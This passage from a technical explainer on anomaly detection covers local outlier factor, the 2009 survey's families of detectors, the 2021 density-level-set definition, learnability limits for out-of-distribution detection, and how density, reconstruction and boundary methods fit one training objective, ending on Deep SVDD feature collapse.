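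The basic technique also fails when normal data are dense in one place and sparse in another. *LOF* (2000), by Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, illustrates this with a loose cluster of 400 points, a tight cluster of 100, and two outliers. One outlier lies just outside the tight cluster. If it is closer to that cluster than neighbours in the loose cluster usually are to each other, no single distance limit will flag it without also flagging points in the loose cluster.

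Their remedy, the *local outlier factor* (LOF), compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. It takes four steps:

1. For every point, find the k-distance, which is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour.
2. For a point p and each of its k nearest neighbours o, compute the reachability distance, reach(p, o) = max{k-distance(o), d(p, o)}, where d is the ordinary distance.
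3. Average these distances over the neighbours of p and take the inverse. The result is the local reachability density, lrd(p).
4. Divide the density of each neighbour, lrd(o), by lrd(p). The average of these ratios is LOF(p).

The maximum in the second step smooths out chance differences between points that lie very close to o. LOF is close to 1 deep inside an evenly spaced cluster, however dense the cluster is.

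Suppose five points lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, another five at 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140, and a lone point at 9. With k = 2, the distance to the second neighbour is 6 for the lone point and at least 10 for each point in the sparse group, so the basic technique ranks the lone point as more normal than every point in that group. For LOF, the reachability distances from 9 to its neighbours at 4 and 3 are 5 and 6, so its local density is 1/5.5, or 0.18. Each neighbour has a local density of 0.67, so the lone point's LOF is 0.67/0.18, or 3.7. No point in either group scores above 1.25.

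Chandola and colleagues explain LOF with a simpler density, k divided by the volume of the smallest sphere around the point that contains its k neighbours. By that formula the lone point scores 4.5, and the points at the ends of both groups score 2 instead of 1.25. The lone point still ranks first, but the two formulas' scores can differ far more when there are more features, because a sphere's volume is proportional to its radius raised to the number of features. In ten dimensions, a point whose neighbours are twice as far from it as they are from their own neighbours scores about 2 by the original formula and 2¹⁰, or 1,024, by the simplified one. A student who programs LOF from the survey therefore can't use thresholds from papers that follow the original.

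The user still has to choose k. Breunig and colleagues recommend at least 10, because smaller values produce outliers by chance even in uniform data. They suggest computing LOF for a range of values and keeping each point's highest score. In one of their examples, with groups of 10, 35 and 500 points, the group of 10 stands out strongly when k is between 10 and 35, and the group of 35 begins to stand out at k = 45. They say that whether 35 similar points are a small cluster of normal data or a set of outliers depends on the application. The user makes that decision by setting the upper end of the range for k.

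Choosing the threshold also takes judgment, because the range of scores differs between datasets. Breunig and colleagues found that the strongest outlier in one test on ice hockey player data scored 2.4, while some scores reached 7 in a set of television pictures described by 64 features.

### Clusters, classes and compression

Clustering programs sort similar observations into groups, and the three clustering assumptions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same data. Suppose that 30 of 100,000 payments are nearly identical frauds by one gang, and the program puts them in a cluster of their own. They are normal under the first assumption because they belong to a cluster, and normal under the second because they lie close to its centre. They are anomalous under the third because the cluster is small, but a small cluster of legitimate school fees would be anomalous too. Chandola and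 colleagues present the third assumption as a remedy for cases where anomalies form clusters, and they note that the first works poorly with programs that force every observation into some cluster.

Once the clusters exist, a clustering technique is fast because it compares a new payment with only a few cluster centres. A nearest-neighbour technique may have to compare it with every stored payment. Without shortcuts, finding the neighbours of every payment in a set of a million takes about 500 billion comparisons. Chandola and colleagues describe several shortcuts, such as dropping a payment from the search as soon as it has enough close neighbours to rule it out as a top anomaly.

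Classification techniques come in two kinds. If an analyst has labels for several normal classes, such as groceries, travel and rent, a program can learn each class and flag a payment that fits none of them. If all the training data belong to one normal class, the program learns a boundary around them, for instance with a one-class support vector machine. Some techniques learn rules and score a new observation by the inverse of the accuracy of the rule that covers it. If the rule was right for 95 of the 100 training examples it covered, the score is 1/0.95, or about 1.05. If it was right for 60 of 100, the score is about 1.67. An observation that no rule covers is an anomaly.

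Information-theoretic techniques look for the observations that make a dataset hard to describe. Let C(D) be the complexity of the dataset D. The basic technique looks for the smallest subset I that makes C(D) − C(D − I) as large as possible. One measure of complexity is entropy, which is higher when values are harder to predict. If seven payments are in euros and one is in yen, the entropy of the currency is 0.54 bits. Removing the yen payment lowers the entropy to zero, while removing a euro payment raises it to 0.59, so the yen payment is the anomaly.

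This technique has two conflicting goals, since removing everything would also leave a very simple dataset. Trying every subset is impractical beyond small datasets, because even 30 payments have more than a billion subsets. Versions used in practice search only approximately. Chandola and colleagues add that such measures often detect anomalies only when there are many of them. If one payment in a million is in yen, for example, the entropy is only about 0.00002 bits, so removing that payment hardly changes it.

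Spectral techniques find combinations of features that capture most of the variation in normal data, usually with principal component analysis. Anomalies can then show up in the combinations that hardly vary. In the example of heights and weights, the difference between the two varies little from person to person, but it is extreme for the tall, light person.

### Clusters on a circle

Chandola and colleagues use three imaginary two-dimensional datasets to compare the families. In the first, normal observations form one tight cluster, a few anomalies lie far away, and a representative set of normal examples is available for training. The assumptions of all six families hold, so any of them will find the anomalies.

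In the second dataset, normal observations form many tight clusters whose centres lie on a circle, and a few anomalies lie in the middle. A one-class classifier may draw a single boundary around the whole circle and miss the anomalies inside it. If each cluster has its own label, a multi-class classifier may draw a boundary around each cluster and detect the anomalies. A mixture of Gaussians may also detect them. Nearest-neighbour and clustering techniques will detect them because they lie far from everything else.

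A statistical technique that fits a single Gaussian rates the anomalies in the middle of the circle as the most normal points. The middle is the mean of the data, so these anomalies have a Mahalanobis distance of about 0, against about 1.4 for the normal clusters. The survey does not apply spectral techniques to this dataset, but projecting the data onto one line would probably fail too. On a horizontal line, the anomalies would land on the same spot as the clusters at the top and bottom of the circle.

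The third dataset is the same as the second, except that the anomalies in the middle form a tight cluster of significant size. Chandola and colleagues say that nearest-neighbour and clustering techniques will now treat them as normal. This is true if k is smaller than the number of anomalies. A larger k would reveal them, as long as each normal cluster has more than k members. The third clustering assumption could also reveal them if the middle cluster is smaller than the others. Neither approach works if the middle cluster is as large as the others.

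The survey's drawing uses squares for anomalies and circles for normal observations. Without these marks, the cluster in the middle could look like another normal cluster. A detector with a separate set of normal examples could still find it, because none of those examples would lie in the middle. But someone would first have to decide what is normal and collect those examples.

### Choosing a family, and what the survey omits

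Real data have more than two dimensions, and Chandola and colleagues give only general advice for them. With many features, distances no longer separate normal from anomalous observations well, which hurts nearest-neighbour and clustering techniques. Spectral techniques address this by mapping the data to a smaller space, but they work only if the anomalies remain visible there. Classification, clustering and statistical techniques are slow to train but usually quick to test a new observation, which suits a bank that has to approve a payment while the customer waits. The other three families do most of their computation when testing a new observation.

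The advice also depends on anomalies being rare. When a worm spreads through a computer network, its traffic can exceed the normal traffic, and an unsupervised technique would then learn the attack as normal behaviour. For such cases, Chandola and colleagues recommend techniques that learn from labelled data.

The survey nevertheless leaves out supervised techniques. The journal version also omits techniques for collective anomalies, which the authors found too different to cover with the rest. This is a substantial gap because many applications involve complex anomalies. The survey does have a section on contextual anomalies. An analyst can apply a technique for point anomalies within each context, or predict what is normal for a context and measure the deviation from that prediction.

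Some families overlap more than the classification suggests. Chandola and colleagues observe that the distance to the k-th neighbour estimates inverse density. If a circle of radius d around a point contains k neighbours, the density there is about k/(πd²). A nearest-neighbour technique therefore flags points of low density, much as a statistical technique does. They also note that one spectral technique computes exactly the Mahalanobis distance when it keeps all the combinations of features.

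These links are scattered through the text, and the survey has no general theory that explains them. Chandola and colleagues thought that a comprehensive survey should ideally also compare the techniques, which was hard without a unified notion of anomalies. They proposed, as future work, unifying the techniques' assumptions in one statistical or machine-learning framework. They cited one limited attempt by Knorr and Ng, who showed in 1997 how distance-based and statistical anomalies are related in two-dimensional data.

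## How does the 2021 review define an anomaly, and what does it assume?

Ruff and colleagues offer the unified notion of anomalies that Chandola and colleagues had asked for. They first define an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality", which is hardly more precise than the older definitions. They then make the two vague parts mathematical by representing the concept of normality as a probability distribution and "considerably" as a threshold on its density.

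### From normal behaviour to a region

The distribution, written P⁺, describes normal behaviour in a given task and need not be Gaussian. If p⁺(x) is its density at the observation x, the set of anomalies is

A = {x : p⁺(x) ≤ τ},

where the threshold τ is so low that normal observations rarely fall into A. Since x can also be a whole sequence and p⁺ can depend on a context, the formula covers point, collective and contextual anomalies.

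A density threshold is useful only if normal observations are concentrated in some region. Ruff and colleagues call this the *concentration assumption*: for some τ, the region where the density exceeds τ is not empty and has a small volume (a length if there is one feature, an area if there are two). Normal observations may still occur anywhere. For example, a Gaussian variable can take any value, but most of its values lie near the mean. A lottery that draws every six-digit number with equal probability violates the assumption, so a density threshold flags either all draws or none.

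To fix τ, the analyst chooses a probability α and looks for the smallest region that contains a normal observation with probability at least 1 − α. This is the density level set

C_α = {x : p⁺(x) > τ_α},

and the detector flags everything outside it. The smallest region has this form because the way to collect 95% of the probability in as little space as possible is to take the densest places first. For the standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, α = 0.05 gives the interval from −1.96 to 1.96. The density at both ends is about 0.058, so that is the threshold. Other intervals also contain 95% of the values, such as the one from −1.75 to 2.33, but they are longer (4.08 against 3.92). The idea is older than the review. According to *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking* (2017), it goes back to work on "minimum volume sets" by Einmahl and Mason in 1992 and Polonik in 1997.

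With clean data, α is also the false alarm rate, so the right value depends on the application. A program that monitors a million network events a day would raise 50,000 false alarms a day at α = 0.05. A hospital may accept a high rate if a missed disease is worse than an unnecessary second test.

People seldom know P⁺. Ruff and colleagues mention exceptions, namely certain laws of physics and cases where the user defines what is normal, as legislators do. Otherwise the analyst has to estimate the region from data. The obvious way is to estimate the density, compute it at each of, say, 100 training observations, and put the threshold between the fifth and sixth lowest values. The review's formula for this step contains a slip. It uses the smallest threshold that leaves at least 95% of the observations above it, which is zero whenever all the estimated densities are positive. The formula should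 use the largest such threshold.

Estimating the whole density takes a lot of data because it means estimating the level sets for every α at once. Some methods therefore estimate the boundary for a single α directly. They need less data, but a boundary alone is not enough to rank the observations outside it.

### Noise and contamination

The estimate above works if the training data come from P⁺ alone. In practice, measurements contain noise, which widens the region. If readings follow the standard Gaussian and the instrument adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the recorded values have a standard deviation of 1.12 and the limits widen to ±2.19. A recorded value of 2.1 no longer falls outside them.

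*Contamination* means that undetected anomalies have got into the training data. An engineer may, for instance, have recorded "normal" operation after a machine had already begun to wear out. If η is the share of anomalies and P⁻ their distribution, the data come from a mixture of the kind Eskin used:

P = (1 − η)P⁺ + ηP⁻.

Suppose 10% of the training readings are anomalies spread evenly between −10 and 10, and the rest follow the standard Gaussian. The smallest region with 95% of these data runs from −5 to 5, since it holds practically all the normal readings and half of the anomalies. A detector with these limits raises almost no false alarms but misses half of the anomalies. With the limits from clean data, ±1.96, it would miss only 20%.

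Ruff and colleagues point out that a larger α makes a detector more robust to contamination. In this example, α = 0.125 restores the limits to ±1.96. But the analyst needs η and P⁻ to calculate that value, and generally cannot learn them from unlabelled data. *Deep Active Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2018) illustrates the difficulty with a dense cluster and some scattered points, where the anomalies may be in either group or both. The analyst's choice of model in effect determines which group is treated as anomalous, because a very simple model would probably give the cluster the higher scores.

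Detectors that keep learning while in use can contaminate their own data. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied detectors that store the new observations that look most anomalous and compare later observations with them. When anomalies made up at most 10% of the data and arrived in bursts, more than 90% of the stored "anomalies" were normal. The AUC fell by 16 percentage points on average.

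### The assumption about anomalies

The definition of A mentions only P⁺, yet the anomaly distribution P⁻ matters even when the training data are clean, because it determines which detector is best. Suppose a bank knows both distributions and wants the highest possible recall at a false alarm rate of α. If it flags the region R, its false alarm rate is the integral of p⁺ over R, and its recall is the integral of p⁻ over R. The bank has a budget of false alarms and should spend it where each false alarm buys the most frauds. It should therefore flag x if

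p⁻(x) / p⁺(x) > c,

with c chosen so that the false alarm rate is exactly α. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, and the proof is short. Call the region R\* and compare it with any other region R whose false alarm rate is at most α. The quantity p⁻ − c·p⁺ is positive inside R\* and zero or negative outside, so its integral over R\* is at least as large as its integral over R:

recall(R\*) − c·α ≥ recall(R) − c·(false alarm rate of R).

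Since the false alarm rate of R is at most α, the right-hand side is at least recall(R) − c·α. Therefore, R\* has at least as high a recall as R.

If anomalies are equally likely everywhere, p⁻ is a constant u, and the ratio u / p⁺(x) exceeds c exactly where p⁺(x) is below u/c. The best test is then a density threshold, as in the 2021 definition. Ruff and colleagues say that the one-class support vector machine and other well-known methods implicitly make this assumption. They describe it as a default when nothing is known about the anomalies, and warn that such assumptions are critical but authors often leave them unstated. The assumption also requires a bounded data space, because no distribution can be uniform over an infinite line.

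*Learning Minimum Volume Sets and Anomaly Detectors from KNN Graphs* (2016) makes a weaker assumption, that the density of anomalies never exceeds some constant C, and gets a weaker guarantee. The share of missed anomalies is at most C times the volume of the accepted region, so the smallest region gives the lowest limit. If C is 0.1 per unit, the interval from −1.96 to 1.96 misses at most 39% of anomalies. This limits how many are missed in the worst case, but another region may still miss fewer anomalies of a particular kind.

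In *Optimal Single-Class Classification Strategies* (2006), El-Yaniv and Nisenson found no formal justification in the literature for flagging low densities and looked for one. They treated detection as a game between a designer who knows P⁺ exactly and an adversary who chooses P⁻. If the detector must give a definite yes or no, flagging the least probable events is the best strategy in the worst case, provided the adversary's options meet certain symmetry conditions. Roughly, an adversary who can favour a common event over a rare one must also be able to do the reverse.

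Their counterexample shows that a density threshold can otherwise choose the wrong event to flag. Three events have probabilities of 6%, 9% and 85% in normal data, and the false alarm rate may not exceed 10%. The detector can therefore flag the first event or the second, but not both. A density threshold picks the first because it is rarer in normal data. But if the events' probabilities among anomalies are 1%, 2% and 97%, flagging the second catches twice as many anomalies.

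### A sensor stuck at zero

Suppose a sensor's normal readings follow the standard Gaussian. One detector flags readings beyond 1.96 in either direction. Another flags readings within 0.063 of zero. Each flags 5% of normal readings, but they catch very different faults:

| Fault | Recall, beyond 1.96 | Recall, within 0.063 of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Readings spread evenly from −10 to 10 | 80% | 0.6% |
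| Gaussian readings with three times the usual spread | 51% | 1.7% |
| Sensor stuck at zero | 0% | 100% |
| Sensor loses the minus sign | 5% | 5% |

The second detector looks absurd because people usually expect faults to produce extreme values. That is an assumption about P⁻, which the normal readings neither support nor contradict. Under the 2021 definition, a reading of zero is the least anomalous because the density is highest there, yet an engineer would still call a sensor stuck at zero faulty. The definition also treats the one in 20 readings from a healthy sensor that lie more than 1.96 from zero as anomalies.

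An engineer who expects both kinds of fault can divide the false alarms between them. A detector that flags readings more than 2.24 from zero or within 0.031 of it still has a false alarm rate of 5%. It catches the sensor stuck at zero and 78% of the evenly spread readings, so covering both faults loses few detections, but it misses a sensor stuck at 1. A better feature is the spread of the last ten readings. A healthy sensor practically never repeats a value ten times, so a stuck one falls in a region of very low density, whatever value it is stuck at. But the engineer has to think of stuck sensors beforehand to choose this feature.

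Both detectors fail on the sensor that loses its minus sign because nothing they measure has changed. Its readings are all positive, but their distances from zero have the same distribution as before. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that such failures are unavoidable. For any score computed from a single observation, unless the score practically identifies the observation, some distribution other than P⁺ produces exactly the same distribution of scores. When anomalies come from that distribution, recall equals the false alarm rate at every threshold, which is no better than guessing. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends the proof to show that at least two such distributions exist. Here the second could come from a sensor that makes every reading negative.

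El-Yaniv and Nisenson note that a detector with fixed rules always leaves some event unflagged, and an unrestricted adversary who knows the rules can produce that event every time. Against such an adversary, the designer can do no better than flag 5% of all observations at random, which catches 5% of whatever the adversary produces.

Requiring anomalies to differ greatly from normal data doesn't necessarily help. El-Yaniv and Nisenson also studied adversaries whose distribution must have at least a given Kullback–Leibler divergence from P⁺. If a sensor normally gives 1,024 equally likely readings, one stuck at a single reading has a divergence of 10 bits, the maximum for any distribution over those readings. The adversary can still choose a reading that the detector never flags.

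### What an algorithm can learn from normal data

These results hold even for someone who knows P⁺ exactly. Researchers have also studied what an algorithm can learn from a finite sample, mostly for *out-of-distribution detection*, in which a program that sorts inputs into known classes must also notice inputs from a different distribution than its training data. With only one known class, this becomes a form of anomaly detection.

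Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) made the question precise in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, which won an Outstanding Paper award at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. They begin with a set of possible scenarios, each pairing a distribution of normal data with a distribution of anomalies. The algorithm receives a sample of normal data and picks a rule from a given class. Detection is *learnable* if some algorithm's expected error approaches that of the best rule in the class as the sample grows, at a rate that holds for every scenario.

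If the set contains every conceivable scenario, detection is not learnable for any class that offers a real choice of rules, because normal data and anomalies can overlap. Suppose that 5% of normal payments and half of all frauds look exactly alike. The bank makes fewer errors by accepting these look-alikes if 1% of payments are frauds, but by flagging them if half are. The training data contain only normal payments and are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can make the right choice in both.

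Fang and colleagues proved that even without overlap, detection can remain unlearnable for classes of models with a finite *VC dimension*, a measure of flexibility. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension guarantees learnability. For standard neural networks, they found that detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but that helps little in practice because there are 256³⁰⁷² possible colour pictures of just 32 by 32 pixels, a number with about 7,400 digits.

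Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable. When the list of possible normal distributions is finite and the data space is bounded, the condition is that, for each distribution, a single rule comes close to the lowest possible error both on normal data and on every anomaly distribution that might accompany it. Detection is also learnable if a gap of some minimum width separates anomalies from normal data, the data space is bounded, and the class of rules is suitable. In that case, a nearest-neighbour method works. Benchmarks that researchers call "far", such as handwritten digits against photographs, roughly fit this case. In "near" benchmarks, the two groups resemble each other, so overlap may make detection unlearnable. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work in all scenarios.

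Ranking observations instead of drawing a boundary does not avoid the problem, even though the AUC does not depend on how common anomalies are. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved similar impossibility results for the AUC. When different anomaly distributions overlap the normal one in different places, no single ranking is best for all of them. In the sensor example, ranking readings by their distance from zero gives an AUC of 92% for the evenly spread fault and 0% for the sensor stuck at zero. The opposite ranking gives 8% and 100%.

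Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, thought these results too pessimistic, because detectors often work reasonably well in practice. They distinguished two kinds of guarantee. With *uniform* learnability, one can state in advance how many examples are enough for every scenario. With *non-uniform* learnability, the algorithm stops by itself once it has enough, but nobody can say beforehand when that will be. The weaker guarantee is available in several cases where the stronger one is not:

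| What one assumes about normal data and anomalies | Non-uniform learnability | Uniform learnability |
|---|---|---|
| They do not overlap | no | no |
| A gap of known width separates them | yes | if the normal region also has a known maximum size |
| They do not overlap, and one of the two densities changes smoothly at a known rate | yes | if the normal region also has a known maximum size |
| They do not overlap, and the normal region is convex (has no dents or holes) | not with two or more features | not with two or more features |
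| The same, and the normal data have a density | yes | not with two or more features |

Their method for the second row draws a ball around every training example, with a radius equal to the width of the gap, and flags whatever lies outside all the balls. No anomaly can lie inside a ball, so the detector misses none, and false alarms become rarer as more examples fill in the normal region. This is the nearest-neighbour technique from the 2009 survey with k = 1, except that the assumed width of the gap sets the threshold, which users of the survey's technique have to choose themselves.

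The fourth row fails because almost all normal data may lie on the edge of their region. For example, if they lie on a circle, joining any finite number of them with straight lines produces a polygon inside the circle that covers almost none of the normal data. In the last row, the data have a density, so the edge has probability zero and this cannot happen.

For the first row, Garov and Chaudhuri also showed that no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below π(1 − π) in every scenario without overlap, where π is the share of anomalies among new observations. With 10% anomalies, this bound is 9%, while a program that labels everything normal has an error of 10%. They also disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension is enough if the class contains a perfect rule for each scenario. In their counterexample, each rule accepts every number between 0 and 1 except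 one. This amounts to detecting a sensor stuck at an unknown value that a healthy sensor never shows.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks happen to have good properties, such as gaps. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The gap between digits and photographs in a benchmark is also wider than the gap a bank can expect between honest payments and careful fraud.

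All of these results assume that normal behaviour stays the same. Balachandran proved a further limit for detectors that get no labels after deployment, when normal behaviour can change. For example, 145 of 1,000 new observations might look as unusual as the most unusual tenth of the old normal data. This could be because 50 are anomalies and the other 95 are the usual tenth of the 950 normal observations, or because normal behaviour has changed and all 1,000 are normal. If the false alarm rate must stay at or below 10% in the second case, the detector can flag only about 100 observations. It cannot tell the 145 apart, so in the first case it catches at most 100/145, or 69%, of the anomalies. In general the limit is α / (π + α(1 − π)), where α is the highest false alarm rate allowed and π is the share of observations that are anomalies. Balachandran's own method for setting the threshold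 without labels reached a median of 67% of the recall that ideal calibration would have given.

### How far the definition unifies the field

The 2009 survey already contained the central idea as the assumption behind its statistical family of methods, and Ruff and colleagues made it the definition for the whole field. Most other families can then count as different ways of estimating the same region, as the link between neighbour distance and density suggests. The definition also helps explain why two detectors give different results. They may use a different P⁺ or α, rest on different assumptions about P⁻, or estimate the same region with different accuracy.

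The definition is general only in its form, though, as an answer to the 2009 request. In the example of the student's watch, P⁺ can describe the student's own payments or those in the street of jewellers, and the definition allows either. The right α also differs between tasks.

The choice of features also remains open, and including all of them doesn't solve the problem. *No Free Lunch* (2023) argues that each added feature makes anomalies in the others harder to detect, so that a detector for every kind of anomaly is impossible. *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (2023) reports the underlying result for a simplified Gaussian setting: recall minus the false alarm rate falls in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of features. For example, suppose all features are independent and Gaussian, and an anomaly deviates by four standard deviations in one of them. At a false alarm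 rate of 5%, a density threshold catches 98% of such anomalies if that feature is the only one, about 29% if there are 100 features, and about 10% if there are 1,000. The analyst therefore has to leave out irrelevant features before knowing which one the next anomaly will affect.

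## How do classical and deep methods become variants of one formula?

The definition of an anomaly as a low-density observation leaves open how to train a detector. Ruff and colleagues answer with one training objective, and their review writes more than 30 methods as versions of it. Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ) + ℛ(f, φ, θ).

This is the average loss over the n training observations plus a regularisation term, which penalises or rules out unwanted solutions. The label yᵢ is +1 for a normal observation and −1 for an anomaly, and it drops out when there are no labels. The designer of a detector makes five choices, shown here for a very old method and for one that uses a neural network:

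| Component | What the designer chooses | Gaussian density | One-Class Deep SVDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss ℓ | what each output s of the model costs | −log s | s |
| Model f | the number computed for an observation | the density at that point | the squared distance from a centre |
| Feature map φ | the quantities the model works on | the raw data | the output of a trained network |
| Regularisation ℛ | which solutions to discourage or forbid | none | large weights, and networks that ignore their input |
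| Inference mode | one best θ, or an average over many | one best | one best |

After training, a new observation's anomaly score is the model's output for it, or the negative logarithm of that output if the model is a density.

For the last component, most methods keep only the best θ, but a Bayesian method keeps a probability distribution over θ and averages the model's output over it. With eight bus journeys, many means and spreads fit the data about equally well, and averaging over them makes the detector less sure that a slow journey is impossible. Exact averaging takes too much computation for deep networks, so most Bayesian detectors are shallow.

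Ruff and colleagues group the methods by whether their model is a density, a reconstruction or a boundary. Each group includes both classical and deep methods.

### Densities: from one Gaussian to a normalizing flow

Density methods use the loss −log s, so training makes the observed data as probable as possible. For a single feature and a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the loss of one observation is

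(x − μ)² / (2σ²) + log σ + constant.

Its average is lowest when μ is the mean of the data and σ² is the average squared distance from that mean. With several features, half the squared Mahalanobis distance replaces the first term, so the Gaussian density and the Mahalanobis distance rank observations identically.

A single Gaussian has only one centre. *Kernel density estimation* instead puts a small bump on every training observation and averages the bumps. Apart from a constant factor, the estimate is

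f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²),

where a larger γ makes the bumps narrower. On the ring of clusters in the 2009 survey, where a Gaussian rates the empty middle as the most normal place, narrow bumps leave the middle with almost no density.

Despite this difference, the kernel estimate is also a distance from a mean. The bump is the Gaussian kernel k(x, xᵢ), which has a feature map φ. Let μ now be the average of the mapped training observations φ(xᵢ). Then

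‖φ(x) − μ‖² = 1 − 2f(x) + ‖μ‖²,

because k(x, x) = 1 and the inner product of φ(x) and μ is the average of the kernels, which is f(x). Since ‖μ‖² is the same for every x, the points far from the mean in feature space are exactly the points of low density in the original space.

A *normalizing flow* replaces the fixed kernel with a trained network. The network turns a point z from a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian, into an observation x = φ_ω(z), where ω stands for the network's weights. Every layer is invertible, so a program can also run the network backwards. To score x, it finds the matching z, looks up the density there and corrects for stretching:

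p(x) = p_z(φ_ω⁻¹(x)) × |det J(x)|.

J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the backward map, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which that map expands or shrinks volumes near x.

The simplest flow is x = μ + σz. Its backward map is z = (x − μ)/σ, with derivative 1/σ, so −log p(x) equals the Gaussian loss above. A deep flow keeps the loss and the Gaussian for z but replaces the straight line with many curved layers. Both flows need the correction for stretching, which produces the term log σ in the simple flow. Without that term, a very large σ would map every observation to a z near 0 and bring the loss close to its minimum, whatever the data.

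The number of observations the kernel estimate needs grows exponentially with the number of features, and deep density models are partly an attempt to avoid this. Flows are one such model, but their design is tightly constrained. Engineers usually build layers whose derivative matrix is triangular, because its determinant is then the product of the diagonal entries. Invertibility also forces z to have as many dimensions as x, so a flow can't compress a picture, even though natural pictures vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels.

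### Reconstructions: from principal components to autoencoders

A reconstruction method compresses an observation, rebuilds it and uses the error as the anomaly score. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) does this with straight directions. After subtracting the mean from the data, it reduces each observation x to a few numbers, z = Wx, and rebuilds the observation as Wᵀz. It chooses W to minimise

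(1/n) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − WᵀWxᵢ‖², subject to WWᵀ = I.

The constraint makes the rows of W perpendicular to each other and of length 1, and it takes the place of the regularisation term in the general objective. The loss is the error itself.

Textbooks often introduce PCA as a search for the directions in which the data vary most. By Pythagoras' theorem this comes to the same thing, since

‖x‖² = ‖Wx‖² + ‖x − WᵀWx‖².

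The data fix the left side, so making the error small means making the part that W keeps large.

In the example of adults' heights and weights from the 2009 survey's methods, the two features have a correlation of 0.8 and are measured in standard deviations. The main direction combines height and weight equally and accounts for 90% of the variance. A person two standard deviations above average in both lies exactly on it, so the error is 0. For someone equally tall but two standard deviations lighter than average, the compressed number is 0, PCA rebuilds the average person, and the error is 2² + 2² = 8. The Mahalanobis distance ranked the two people in the same order, but PCA ignores deviations along the main direction, so even a person 20 standard deviations above average in both features would have an error of 0. Ruff and colleagues mention that PCA can miss such extreme but well-proportioned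 observations.

*Kernel PCA* applies the same formula to φ(x) instead of x, so straight directions in feature space become curves in the original space. If the method keeps no directions and rebuilds every observation as the mean, the error is the distance from the mean in feature space. With a Gaussian kernel, ranking observations by this error gives the same order as kernel density estimation.

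An *autoencoder* uses two neural networks, an encoder φ_e and a decoder φ_d, and minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − φ_d(φ_e(xᵢ))‖² + ℛ.

If both networks are linear, the best solution keeps the same subspace as PCA. Nonlinear layers let the autoencoder follow a curved shape. If normal data lie on a crescent, for instance, the position along the crescent is enough to rebuild each point, whereas PCA with one direction can only rebuild points on a straight line. Both methods rebuild an observation from a short description and measure the squared error.

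Without a restriction, the two networks of an autoencoder could copy their input and reach zero error on both normal data and anomalies. The usual restriction is a narrow middle layer, or bottleneck. Denoising autoencoders instead receive a corrupted input and learn to return the clean original, and contractive autoencoders add a penalty when a small change in the input causes a large change in the code. These restrictions depend on assumptions about the application. For example, an engineer who trains a denoising autoencoder should add the kind of noise that the detector ought to ignore.

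The group overlaps with density estimation, because PCA can also be derived by fitting a particular Gaussian, and a *variational autoencoder*, which encodes each observation as a probability distribution, approximately maximises the likelihood of the data.

### Boundaries: from the smallest sphere to Deep SVDD

The last group of methods skips the density and draws a boundary directly. *Support vector data description* (SVDD) looks for a small sphere that contains most of the data. With centre c and radius R, it minimises

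(1/n) Σᵢ max(0, ‖xᵢ − c‖² − R²) + νR².

Observations inside the sphere have zero loss, and those outside have a loss equal to the amount by which their squared distance from the center exceeds R². The user sets ν between 0 and 1. Enlarging R² by a small amount δ raises the penalty by νδ and lowers the average loss by δ times the share of observations outside. This reduces the total as long as the share outside is greater than ν, so the best sphere leaves out at most a share ν of the observations. With clean training data, ν is therefore roughly the false alarm rate.

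*One-Class Classification* (2021) correctly states that ν is a lower bound on the share of observations outside or on the sphere. Ruff and colleagues make a slip here, describing it as a lower bound on the share inside or on the sphere.

The penalty νR² rests on the assumption that anomalies are equally likely everywhere in a bounded space. Under that assumption, the expected loss from missing them is at most R² times the share of the space that the sphere fills. Ruff and colleagues replace that share with its maximum, 1, to obtain the penalty. The bound is loose when the sphere fills little of the space, but it shows why a method without any examples of anomalies penalizes a large sphere.

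A sphere around the raw data fits few real datasets, so SVDD is usually combined with a kernel. The centre is then a weighted average of the mapped training observations, with weights αᵢ that add up to 1 and cannot exceed 1/(νn). For a Gaussian kernel, the squared distance of x from the centre is

constant − 2 Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ).

This is the formula for kernel density estimation with unequal weights. If ν = 1, every weight must be 1/n, and the two methods rank all observations identically. With a smaller ν, only observations on or outside the sphere have positive weights, so a program can discard the others.

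The *one-class support vector machine* replaces the sphere with a plane in feature space that separates most of the data from the origin with the widest possible margin. With a Gaussian kernel, it is equivalent to SVDD. Since k(x, x) = 1, all mapped observations lie on a sphere of radius 1, and a plane cuts the same kind of cap from its surface as a second sphere does.

*Deep SVDD* keeps the sphere but trains the feature map. In its simpler version, One-Class Deep SVDD, the radius disappears too, and training minimises

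(1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ_ω(xᵢ) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σ_l ‖W^l‖².

The second sum runs over the layers l of the network and penalises large weights W^l, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. The anomaly score is the squared distance from c. In kernel SVDD, the user chooses the features by choosing a kernel, and training can only move and resize the sphere, whereas training in Deep SVDD can also move the data in feature space.

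### When the features collapse

This freedom lets the network reach zero loss by mapping every input to c, but then all scores are equal and the detector is useless. Ruff and colleagues call this *feature map collapse*, and other papers call it hypersphere collapse. *Constrained Adaptive Projection with Pretrained Features for Anomaly Detection* (2021) gives the simplest case, in which all weights are zero and the network has the same output for every input. If c equals that output, the loss is zero, and the penalty on large weights also favours this solution.

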